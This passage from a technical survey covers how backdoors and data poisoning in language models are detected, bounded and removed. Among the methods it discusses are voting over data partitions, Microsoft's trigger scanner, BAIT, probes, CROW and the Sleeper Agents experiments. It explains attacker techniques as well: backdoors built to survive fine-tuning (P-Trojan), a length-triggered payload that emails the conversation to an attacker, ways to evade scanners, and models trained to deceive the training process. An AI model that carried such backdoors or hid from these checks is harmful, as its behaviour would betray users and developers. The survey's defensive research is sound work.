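All of this evidence is experimental, so a new attack might defeat either method. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The method splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer. A hash of each example's content alone decides which part it goes into, so inserting a document cannot move any other document to a different part.

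Suppose the winning answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up gets n₂. An inserted document lands in one part and can therefore affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After m insertions, the lead is at least n₁ − n₂ − 2m, so the answer cannot change as long as

2m < n₁ − n₂

In a unanimous vote, the lead is k, so withstanding 250 poisoned documents requires k to be more than 500, since exactly 500 would allow a tie. Real votes are rarely unanimous. If the winner had 70% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the lead would be half of k, and the developer would need more than 1,000 parts. Even with unanimous votes, withstanding the 500,000 documents in the experiment with agents that run commands would take more than a million parts.

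The guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains.

Splitting the data leaves each model with less to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of pictures that could be inserted or deleted while the method still guaranteed a correct answer for half of the test pictures.

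| Dataset | Parts | Pictures per part | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none (under half correct) |

Digits are so easy to recognize that a model can learn something useful from 20 of them. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 weakened the guarantee, because the individual models became less accurate and their votes more divided.

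Language is much harder to learn than either dataset. If a developer split ten trillion tokens into 501 parts, each would contain about 20 billion. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 1 billion weights. The developer would end up with 501 small models instead of one frontier model, and would have to run all of them to answer each question.

Later work has not removed this difficulty. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures an upper limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided its models learn from their data as efficiently as possible.

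The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which a single document can take over a model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were not enough to plant a gibberish backdoor, however little clean text the model was trained on. If the same were true of the model trained on each part, five parts might be enough to resist 250 documents, because the attacker would need more than 100 in each of three parts to win a majority. This is a rough estimate for one simple payload, and it assumes that the clean models agree. But splitting the data five ways would be far more practical than splitting it 501 ways.

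Clean models usually agree on labels, and when 500 of them judge whether a picture shows a cat, their votes are easy to count. But if the models are asked for a waffle recipe, they may write 500 different ones, with one vote each. They could instead vote on one token at a time, but the vote might split among "mix", "whisk" and "stir", and a few poisoned documents could then decide the winner. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, the guarantee for a whole answer is only as strong as the guarantee for the token with the closest vote.

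Token-by-token voting can still work well in practice. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a test with 20 copies of a 1-billion-weight language model, each trained on a different part of a preference dataset. The attacker had manipulated 10% of the data to make the models mention a chosen subject, such as Starbucks, in their answers. The attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model trained on all the data, depending on the subject and on how much randomness the testers allowed, but only 0% to 3% of the time with voting. By Levine and Feizi's calculation, even a unanimous vote of 20 guarantees protection against only nine inserted examples, so most of this protection was not guaranteed. The experiment changed only preference training.

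### The cost of making a model less sensitive

A backdoor makes a model extremely sensitive to a small feature of its input. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies a defence that penalises such sensitivity. During training, the model minimises

average loss + (κ/2) × average of (gradient of the loss with respect to the input)²

The gradient here measures how much the loss changes when the input changes slightly, and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

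Granziol's proofs concern kernel regression, a method that makes a prediction by combining the labels of the training examples, taking account of how similar each one is to the new input. It is an exact mathematical model of certain idealised, very wide neural networks. If an attacker inserts m nearly identical poisoned examples with label y, the prediction for a triggered input shifts by about

y × m / (nλ + m)

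where n is the size of the training set and λ is the strength of an ordinary penalty on complicated solutions. The shift grows with m and then levels off. Granziol also proves that such poison can work while leaving almost no trace in one measure of the model's sensitivity.

By a further theorem, increasing κ always reduces the number of independent patterns the model can fit and increases its error on the training data. The penalty therefore weakens the poison by making the model less able to learn in general.

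Granziol concludes that "no defence can eliminate poisoning without sacrificing expressive power", but the proof covers only one kind of penalty in kernel regression. A filter that deleted every poisoned example and nothing else would remove the backdoor without reducing expressive power. Higher training error also does not necessarily mean worse performance on new data.

In experiments with image classifiers, though, a stronger penalty did reduce accuracy on new images. With 2% of the training data poisoned, increasing κ tenfold cut the attack success rate from 82.1% to 6.6% but also lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. Training five times as long with the stronger penalty raised accuracy to 79.1%, but the attack then succeeded 70.7% of the time. Granziol's suggestion that longer training can produce models that are both accurate and robust therefore seems optimistic.

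Granziol did not test language models, and it is doubtful how far any of this applies to them. In the formula above, if λ stays fixed, doubling the clean data doubles the amount of poison needed for the same effect. Souly and colleagues found no such relationship in language models. Small changes also matter more in text than in pictures. Adding "not" to a sentence should change the answer, and so should adding "Ghent" to a question about where to eat waffles. A penalty strong enough to suppress a one-word trigger might therefore seriously damage ordinary comprehension, though nobody has measured this.

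### Changing a run already under way

A developer who becomes suspicious halfway through pretraining cannot switch to voting, because a model that has already trained on all parts of the data cannot be divided into independent models. Starting anti-backdoor learning late would probably also fail, because it relies on keeping the loss on clean examples high from the start, before the model has learned them. But if a tip-off provides some confirmed poisoned examples, the developer could try reversing the training on those at any point.

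The sensitivity penalty is easier to add because it is another term in the loss. However, it would slow every remaining training step, and Granziol trained all the networks from scratch, so there is no evidence about adding it midway. Lowering the learning rate is simpler still. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the attacker needed more poisoned examples when the rate was lower. A lower rate also slows the learning of everything else, and it does not remove a backdoor that the model has already learned.

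Returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the remaining data may be more useful. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests giving less weight to anonymous web text, which a developer could do from that checkpoint onwards. But it is hard to know how far back to go. In Souly and colleagues' two largest models, the backdoor planted with 250 documents appeared 40% to 50% of the way through training, so a developer who discovered such an attack near the end would have to repeat at least half the run.

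If post-training has not yet begun, the developer could also split the post-training data and train several models from the same pretrained checkpoint, which avoids repeating pretraining. Levine and Feizi used a similar method for cases where an attacker can change labels but not pictures. Their models shared what had been learned from all the pictures without labels, and with CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 90.9%. For a language model, though, the guarantee would not cover poison in the shared pretraining data.

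Defensive poisoning is the most plausible choice in an emergency because it fits into fine-tuning the developer would do anyway. On four processors, Kim and Lee's fine-tuning took five to eight hours and the neutralising stage took less than one hour. A frontier model would take much longer, and the developer would still have to find out whether the unknown backdoor was gone.

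## Testing a trained model for an unknown backdoor

Ordinary test prompts hardly ever contain a backdoor's trigger, so even a large test of a finished model can miss the backdoor. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a test with 10,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of activating the backdoor.

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), examined 41 language models with a backdoor that made them repeat one fixed sentence. Given 57 ordinary prompts each, 35 of the models never produced the sentence. With the trigger added, 40 of the 41 produced it at least 96% of the time.

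Testers cannot try every possible trigger either. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10^22 strings of five tokens. At a million strings a second, trying them all would take about a billion years. Detection methods therefore need to narrow the search or look for signs of a backdoor that appear without the trigger.

### Getting a model to repeat its poison

Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their four-step scanner uses this tendency to collect possible triggers. It needs white-box access but no further training.

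The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation. The model continues with the kind of text that followed this marker in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model samples its output. Across the model families with the fixed-sentence backdoor, the average share of outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 54% to 95%.

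The method then searches the outputs for recurring text. After removing duplicates and standard phrases, it breaks each output into overlapping fragments of four to six characters and groups outputs that share distinctive fragments. Within each group, it keeps the fragments found in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

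These strings still include harmless phrases, so the scanner cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts and calculates a score, averaged over the prompts:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-likelihood of the usual answer

A lower score is more suspicious. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended strongly to one another, but the tokens of the question after it hardly attended to the trigger. The attention term measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate.

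Entropy measures how random the model's choice of each next word is. It is high when the model starts describing the sky, because the description could begin in many ways, but a trigger that forces one fixed sentence brings it close to zero. The last term measures how probable the model's usual answer remains when the candidate trigger is in the prompt. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, the weights a, b and c were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The full formula also penalises candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single word.

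In the last step, the scanner puts each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates in front of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and what the main ingredient in guacamole is. The answers normally have little in common, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate makes them nearly identical. This would detect the backdoor in the cooking assistant if "Ghent" always produced the same couplet.

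### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors (88%), in models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In three of the five it missed, the scoring step picked out part of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the strings the scanner had kept.

The method raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, an actual false positive rate as high as 20% would still give this result about one time in twenty. One clean model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

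The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because fragments of it often activated the backdoors. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove this advantage by further training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made models write insecure code, and their scanner detected it in five of six models. In the last step of this test, a program checked the models' code for security flaws, and the scanner reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled the number of flaws. They therefore had to know what kind of damage to measure, although they say their method requires no knowledge of the payload. Similarly, the scanner would need a test for rhyme to detect a backdoor that makes an assistant write a different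 rhymed recipe each time.

The experiment also made memorisation easy. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of a fine-tuning set of about 2,600 examples and trained until the models stopped improving. A model might memorise a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus much less strongly. Those documents would also not begin with the marker for a user's turn, so prompting with that marker might not make the model reproduce them. Nobody has shown that the scanner works on a backdoor planted during pretraining.

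Microsoft adds in its summary of the research that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on fixed payloads, and may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

### Working backwards from the payload

Trigger inversion starts with an unwanted behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. If the payload is a known sentence y, the search looks for a string t that makes y as probable as possible across many prompts x:

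maximise the average of log p(y | t + x)

For image models, a program can adjust the pixels of a possible trigger a little at a time, keeping the changes that make the trigger more effective. Text is harder because a program can't turn one word into another in small steps. A method called PICCOLO avoids this problem by replacing each word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the program can adjust gradually. It then looks for the words that end up with high probabilities.

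PICCOLO came out of the TrojAI programme. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced the programme in 2019. Teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger.

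The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it did well on small models when the teams had similar clean and backdoored models for comparison, but it did much worse on large ones. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) found that a pattern visible in the weights of backdoored image classifiers was missing from larger models trained on code. The paper suggests that a large model can spread the change over so many weights that no group of them stands out.

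The leading method in TrojAI's language-model rounds was BAIT, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts. It searches for the payload instead of the trigger. Suppose the cooking assistant's payload is always "Waffles make the heart grow fonder". Training on this sentence teaches the model to start it after the trigger and to continue it once it has started. BAIT puts each token in the vocabulary at the start of the answers to various harmless questions and checks how predictable the next words are. If "make the heart grow fonder" keeps following "Waffles", even in answers about tax, the model probably has a backdoor.

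Reese and colleagues report results as ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. BAIT averaged 0.98 across 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task, and it scored 1 in one of TrojAI's language-model rounds.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own models. They also tried ICLScan, which puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model learns it unusually easily. The table shows the share of fixed-sentence backdoors that each method detected.

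| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The three methods may not have been tested in quite the same way, since BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. Bullwinkel and colleagues also developed one of the three methods they ran. But ICLScan did badly even when they gave it the exact payload.

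### Unreliable backdoors and false alarms

TrojAI's testers found that a detector's perfect score in the competition could depend on how reliably the backdoors worked. The language-model round included only backdoors with an attack success rate above 95%. The testers later ran four detectors that had scored a perfect 1 in that round on 12 models whose backdoors did not meet this threshold. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

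Twelve models is a small sample, and an earlier round on question answering was more reassuring, with the median detector losing less than 0.05 when the testers switched to less reliable backdoors. The finding is still worrying because an attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. The most effective backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* ran the attacker's command on 50.9% of single attempts. That would have been too unreliable for the competition, but it could do serious damage.

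Detectors can raise false alarms because clean models often learn shortcuts, such as associating grass with cows, and anyone who discovers a shortcut can exploit it much like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". A detector that reports one has found a real weakness, but the developer may waste days looking for a nonexistent attacker.

Many detectors also overfit to the models they were developed on. Changes in ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, could make them less accurate. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, so a developer has some reason to run unrelated methods together.

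Despite BAIT's perfect score, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis" and say that conventional detection is inadequate for them. The competition's backdoors had fixed sentences as payloads, the kind BAIT is designed to detect. The programme did little work on models with more than 7 billion weights, reasoning models or agents.

Inversion is even harder when the trigger is a meaning, such as the fact that it is a certain year, rather than a particular string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a known payload. They searched for a change to the model's activations that would produce the payload without any trigger, then compared it with features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler parts. For the cooking assistant, the change would ideally resemble a feature for Belgian cities. The approach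 worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason about its own bad outputs and name the trigger behind them. This could help with triggers that are hard to find by adjusting words, but the developer would presumably still need to recognise a bad output to reward the right answer.

### Reading the activations

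An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers while it processes a prompt. The simplest kind calculates

w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at one layer. Training the probe on labelled prompts sets the weights w and the constant b, so that the result is positive for triggered prompts and negative for ordinary ones. The probe can pick up a trigger before the model has written anything.

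Probes work very well when the defender has triggered prompts to train them on. Reese and colleagues found them effective on language models, often most effective in the early and middle layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language when a prompt contained a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly.

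But the researchers already knew the triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has prompts that activate the backdoor. A developer who has them doesn't need a probe to know that the model is compromised, so the probe is more useful as a monitor that catches other versions of the trigger in live traffic.

A developer without triggered prompts could train a probe on a related distinction, such as the difference between harmful and harmless requests. This may fail against a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one, so the probe would probably classify that request as harmless.

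It is also unclear whether all backdoors leave a distinctive mark. Based on the attention pattern, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes a trigger partly separately from the rest of the prompt. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found much less separation when it studied the language-switching triggers that *Gaperon*'s developers planted during pretraining. It listed the attention heads (the units that carry out attention) most involved in processing the trigger and those that normally control the output language. Depending on the model, 18% to 43% of all the heads on either list were on both. If each list had ten heads, they would share about three to six.

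Both findings can be right, since the backdoors had different payloads and entered at different stages of training. But a payload that uses an ordinary ability, such as writing French or installing software, may run largely through the parts of the model normally used for it. A scanner tuned to fixed sentences could then miss the payload.

### When the trigger is ordinary text

The Microsoft scanner assumes that poisoned data will surface when the model writes freely, and that the trigger will recur in the same words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first assumption on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about a book title that would not have triggered it.

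That test used one sampling setting and texts of 30 tokens, so it did not test the complete scanner. The paper's own method ranked the relevant text second out of 512, just below a meaningless number. An investigator reading the top of that list would have seen the relevant text but might not have guessed what it meant.

Some triggers do not appear in any single prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks triggered either by several short strings scattered across a conversation or by fine-tuning the model. Testing single prompts would miss the scattered strings, and no test of the original model would set off a backdoor that activates only when a customer fine-tunes the model.

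*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. A language model receives information about each token's position, which it needs to tell different word orders apart. The paper showed that a model can learn to misbehave when the input reaches a certain number of tokens, regardless of its content.

Researchers fine-tuned four models with roughly 4 to 7 billion weights to sort news stories by topic, and poisoned some of the examples so that stories of a chosen length got a fixed label. The poisoned models gave that label to at least 96% of stories of that length, while a clean model gave it to about a quarter of them. With as few as 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average.

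To check that position was the cause, Wen and colleagues gave a poisoned model short stories and tripled the spacing between the position numbers without changing the words. The share of stories to which the model assigned the attacker's label rose from 24% to 100%.

In another experiment, the payload was an instruction to an email tool to send the conversation to the attacker. The trigger was the length of the conversation, so the user could set off the backdoor just by continuing to chat. The model produced the instruction with the correct text in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of longer ones. The longest group had only 32 conversations, and the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept.

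Wen and colleagues ran three existing defences against the news-sorting backdoor:

- ONION deletes words that look out of place, on the assumption that the trigger is one of them. At its strictest setting, the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time. The small improvement came from deleting enough words to bring some stories below the trigger length.
- BAIT looks for a fixed payload that stands out whatever the prompt. It found nothing, or an unrelated string.
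- STRIP mixes the input with random text and flags it if the output stays the same, on the assumption that a trigger still works in the mixture. Adding text also makes the input longer. STRIP exposed the backdoor when the original story was just short enough for the extra text to push it over the threshold, but not when it was much shorter.

The researchers did not test the Microsoft scanner, but it would have a basic difficulty here. It might recover some poisoned stories, but none would contain a recurring trigger string.

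They stress that the backdoor is detectable in principle. A tester who thinks to check length can ask similar questions at different lengths and watch for a sudden change. A probe for length would also help, because length remained perfectly readable up to the last layer of the poisoned model but was somewhat harder to read by that point in a clean model. The test takes few resources, and developers could add it to their routine, along with tests that use long conversations, different dates and the names of major companies. But another attacker may choose a property that no tester has thought to vary.

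A clean scan should therefore reassure a developer more about some kinds of backdoor than others. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance of a backdoor, and the scanner never raises false alarms. A clean result lowers that probability to about 3% if the scanner detects 88% of backdoors of the kind the developer fears, but only to about 17% if it detects 20% of them.

### Backdoors that no test can find

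In principle, some backdoors can defeat every practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) showed how a dishonest trainer could plant them. One construction uses a digital signature, a code that a program can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer modifies the model so that it misbehaves when the input carries a valid signature. An outsider who can only query the model cannot feasibly produce a valid signature, so no feasible number of queries will reveal the backdoor.

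White-box access removes this protection because an investigator may notice the signature check even if they cannot forge a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built another backdoor that stays hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concludes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is too broad if it is taken to mean that every backdoor is undetectable. The paper's white-box result covers particular algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, not the way developers train large language models. It also requires the attacker to control the training process, which a vendor or an insider might do but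 someone who posts web pages does not.

### Why labels cannot hide a rule

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that, for a certain kind of poisoning, an attacker who can only poison data cannot get the same protection.

Let V(x) be 1 if an input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker supplies a sample S of m inputs, each with a label that depends on V. For the cooking assistant, the inputs would be questions, and the labels would be rhymed answers if the questions mention Ghent and prose answers if they don't. Nothing else in training depends on V. The inputs come from the same distribution that the attacker will use to judge the finished backdoor.

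Suppose the attack works, so that the trained model misses at most a share ε₁ of the triggers and misfires on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs. Running the model on a new input and checking for the payload then shows, with few errors, whether the input is a trigger. Training followed by this check amounts to a classifier:

h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S produces the payload on x, and 0 otherwise

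Its overall error is at most ε₁ × Pr(V = 1) + ε₀ × Pr(V = 0), which is never more than the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.

The training procedure has therefore learned V from m labelled examples. A defender with m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and expect an equally accurate classifier. So if no efficient procedure can learn a rule, no efficient poisoning attack can plant it, because a successful attack would itself be an efficient procedure for learning the rule.

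A secret key does not help the attacker. If the prompt contains the key, a white-box defender can read it. If the weights contain the key, it can only have got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one backdoor, the trigger was a large number in a secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. Another backdoor used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, a rule that standard training cannot learn. The attackers' models memorised most of their training examples, but on new inputs neither side's models did better than guessing.

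He also tried three published attacks, which respectively used a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words as the trigger. In each case, the defender's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the attacker's. These triggers can evade particular detectors, but they are not hard to learn from good examples.

### Where the examples come from

The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples. Kaneko says that access to the weights does not provide them, and that reconstructing a rule is a separate problem from detecting a backdoor or finding one trigger. His result is of little use to a developer who only suspects a backdoor. It is most useful after an incident, when the developer has logs of the backdoor firing and wants a classifier that will block other versions of the trigger.

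The examples must also represent the whole trigger, since a classifier trained only on complaints about Ghent could miss other Flemish cities.

Trigger inversion can supply some examples. Kaneko used PICCOLO to suggest likely triggers, ran the backdoored model on them, and labelled each one by whether the payload appeared. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to be present. With one or two strings, these labels worked as well as perfect ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy within the 10,000 examples allowed. PICCOLO also used the exact payload, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not have.

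Another difficulty is that Kaneko's definition, taken literally, excludes pretraining poison that states its rule in prose, as the most effective documents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* did. A page of kitchen notes about rhyming, for example, is not a question with a label and does not come from the same distribution as customers' questions.

He does extend the theorem to any data that an efficient program could produce from labelled examples. This may cover documents describing a simple rule, because a program could learn from labelled questions that Ghent matters and then write the kitchen notes. But the theorem doesn't rule out an attack using documents that contain the secret key, since these could describe a rule that no program could learn from examples. It is doubtful that a model could learn to carry out a cryptographic calculation from a description, and anyone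 who found the documents could read the key.

Even where the theorem applies, it assumes that the defender repeats the attacker's training procedure, which could mean another pretraining run if the backdoor was planted in pretraining. A developer would more likely fine-tune an existing model to recognise triggers, as Kaneko did in his experiments, but the proof does not guarantee that this will work with the same number of examples.

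The backdoor in the command experiment is hard to find because the developer has to come across one of its file paths in testing, or one of the documents that mention them in the training data. The difficulty isn't cryptographic, since a model could easily learn to recognise the paths from examples.

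## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

A developer who has found a backdoor, or has good reason to suspect one, can try to train it out of the model. This is easiest when the developer knows the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger may still know which documents contained the poison, or may only suspect that a backdoor exists.

### Training against a known trigger

Suppose the cooking assistant's developer knows that "Ghent" produces the rhymes. The developer can collect ordinary questions with good answers, add the trigger to copies of the questions, and train the model to answer both versions properly:

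loss = average of ℓ(x, y) + average of ℓ(x + t, y)

Here x is a question, y is a good answer, t is the trigger, and ℓ is the usual training loss. The first term preserves the model's abilities, and the second teaches it to ignore the trigger. If the trigger is a meaningless string, the backdoored model can write the good answers itself, since it behaves normally without the string. If the trigger is a real word, someone has to check that the answers still make sense when the word appears in the question.

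Making sure that near variants of the trigger also stop working is harder. Kaneko points out that a defender can block a trigger that is a single token, but not one that is a writing style or a statistical pattern, because the attacker can keep producing new inputs that fit the pattern. Retraining on a few examples might have the same weakness, in which case the model would still rhyme about "Gent" or Bruges.

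Before retraining, the developer should therefore list possible variants of the trigger, such as other spellings, other languages, nearby cities and questions that describe Ghent without naming it. Running the unrepaired model on all of them shows how broad the trigger is. Using only the variants that produce verse, the developer can then train on half and keep the other half for testing. If the held-out variants still produce verse after the repair, the model has learned to ignore specific variants but still has the backdoor.

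If none of 300 prompts produces a rhyme, testers can only rule out a rhyming rate above about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with the same result. Each kind of variant needs its own set of prompts, because success on one kind is weak evidence of success on another.

### Safety training against an unknown trigger

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known test of whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor when the developer doesn't know the trigger. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current date and exploitable code when it gave the next. They also planted a backdoor triggered by a fixed string. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, the trigger made the code up to five times as likely to contain vulnerabilities.

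The researchers then tried three standard methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that brought out the unsafe behaviour and trained the models not to produce it. None reliably removed the backdoors.

The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. They were also unusually persistent in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process, even after further training taught those models to behave the same way without writing out the reasoning.

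Adversarial training could even make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Testers who don't know the trigger will mostly find near misses, and training on these can teach the model to respond only to the exact trigger. If the cooking assistant sometimes rhymed about Bruges, for example, this training might stop those rhymes and leave the ones about Ghent. The developer would then see clean test results and conclude that the repair had worked. Souly and colleagues saw something similar with ordinary clean training, which stopped their backdoor from responding to near misses well before it stopped responding to the real trigger.

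### What later experiments changed

A common objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers planted the backdoors on purpose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own. The experiment also doesn't show how many released models contain backdoors. This is a serious limitation for predicting whether AI systems will develop hidden goals, but it matters much less for removing backdoors, because attackers also plant them on purpose.

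A more relevant difference is that Anthropic's researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models with full control over the data, which an outsider who poisons web pages doesn't have. Two pretraining studies partly address this difference, though both used small models. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived clean post-training, and so did the command-running backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

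In other studies, further training sometimes did remove a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning completely removed a simple backdoor from a model with 1.5 billion weights and left under 5% of it in one with 1 billion. A modified version of the attack was up to 91% persistent in a model with 0.5 billion weights but only 4% persistent in the one with 1.5 billion. The backdoor persisted less in the larger model, the opposite of Anthropic's finding, but both models are far too small to settle how size affects persistence. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that use tools and found outcomes ranging from complete erasure to full persistence.

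An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* describes an attack called P-Trojan, in which the attacker chooses the trigger's tokens so that learning the backdoor and learning the ordinary task change the model's weights in similar directions. Later clean training does little to undo the backdoor, and nearly all of it survived at every model size tested. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents that go through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Both attacks require control over the model's training, which a malicious supplier of checkpoints would have.

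So clean training is worth trying, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no way of telling whether it has worked.

### CROW

Some newer methods aim at features that many backdoors may share. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, start from the way a language model passes its activations through a series of layers. In a clean model, each layer changes the activations only a little. In the backdoored models they examined, a trigger caused abrupt changes, mostly in the early and middle layers. They measure this as

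inconsistency = average of 1 − cos(h_l, h_(l−1))

where h_l is the list of activations at layer l. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so smooth changes give a low score.

The method needs no triggered examples. It takes an ordinary prompt and slightly alters the numbers that represent its words, in whatever direction most increases the inconsistency. This is meant to imitate the disturbance that a trigger would cause. The model then trains to reduce

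loss = usual training loss + α × inconsistency on the altered prompt

Min and colleagues argue that a trigger works by starting a small disturbance that grows from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers amplified it by 20%, it would end up about 340 times as large (1.2³²). If training keeps each layer's amplification factor near 1, the disturbance stays small. This plausibly explains some backdoors, but it doesn't prove that every backdoor needs such growth. A payload that uses the model's ordinary abilities might cause no such disturbance.

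The researchers tested the method on models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, 500 of which were poisoned. Five attacks with different triggers made the models give biased opinions or refuse harmless requests, and a sixth made them insert an extra line into code. The repair used 100 clean examples and took under four minutes on one processor.

The table gives average attack success rates, with the results of ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples for comparison. The last three columns show helpfulness scores out of 10, assigned by another language model.

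| Model | Payload | Success, no repair | Success, fine-tuning | Success, CROW | Helpfulness, no repair | Helpfulness, fine-tuning | Helpfulness, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
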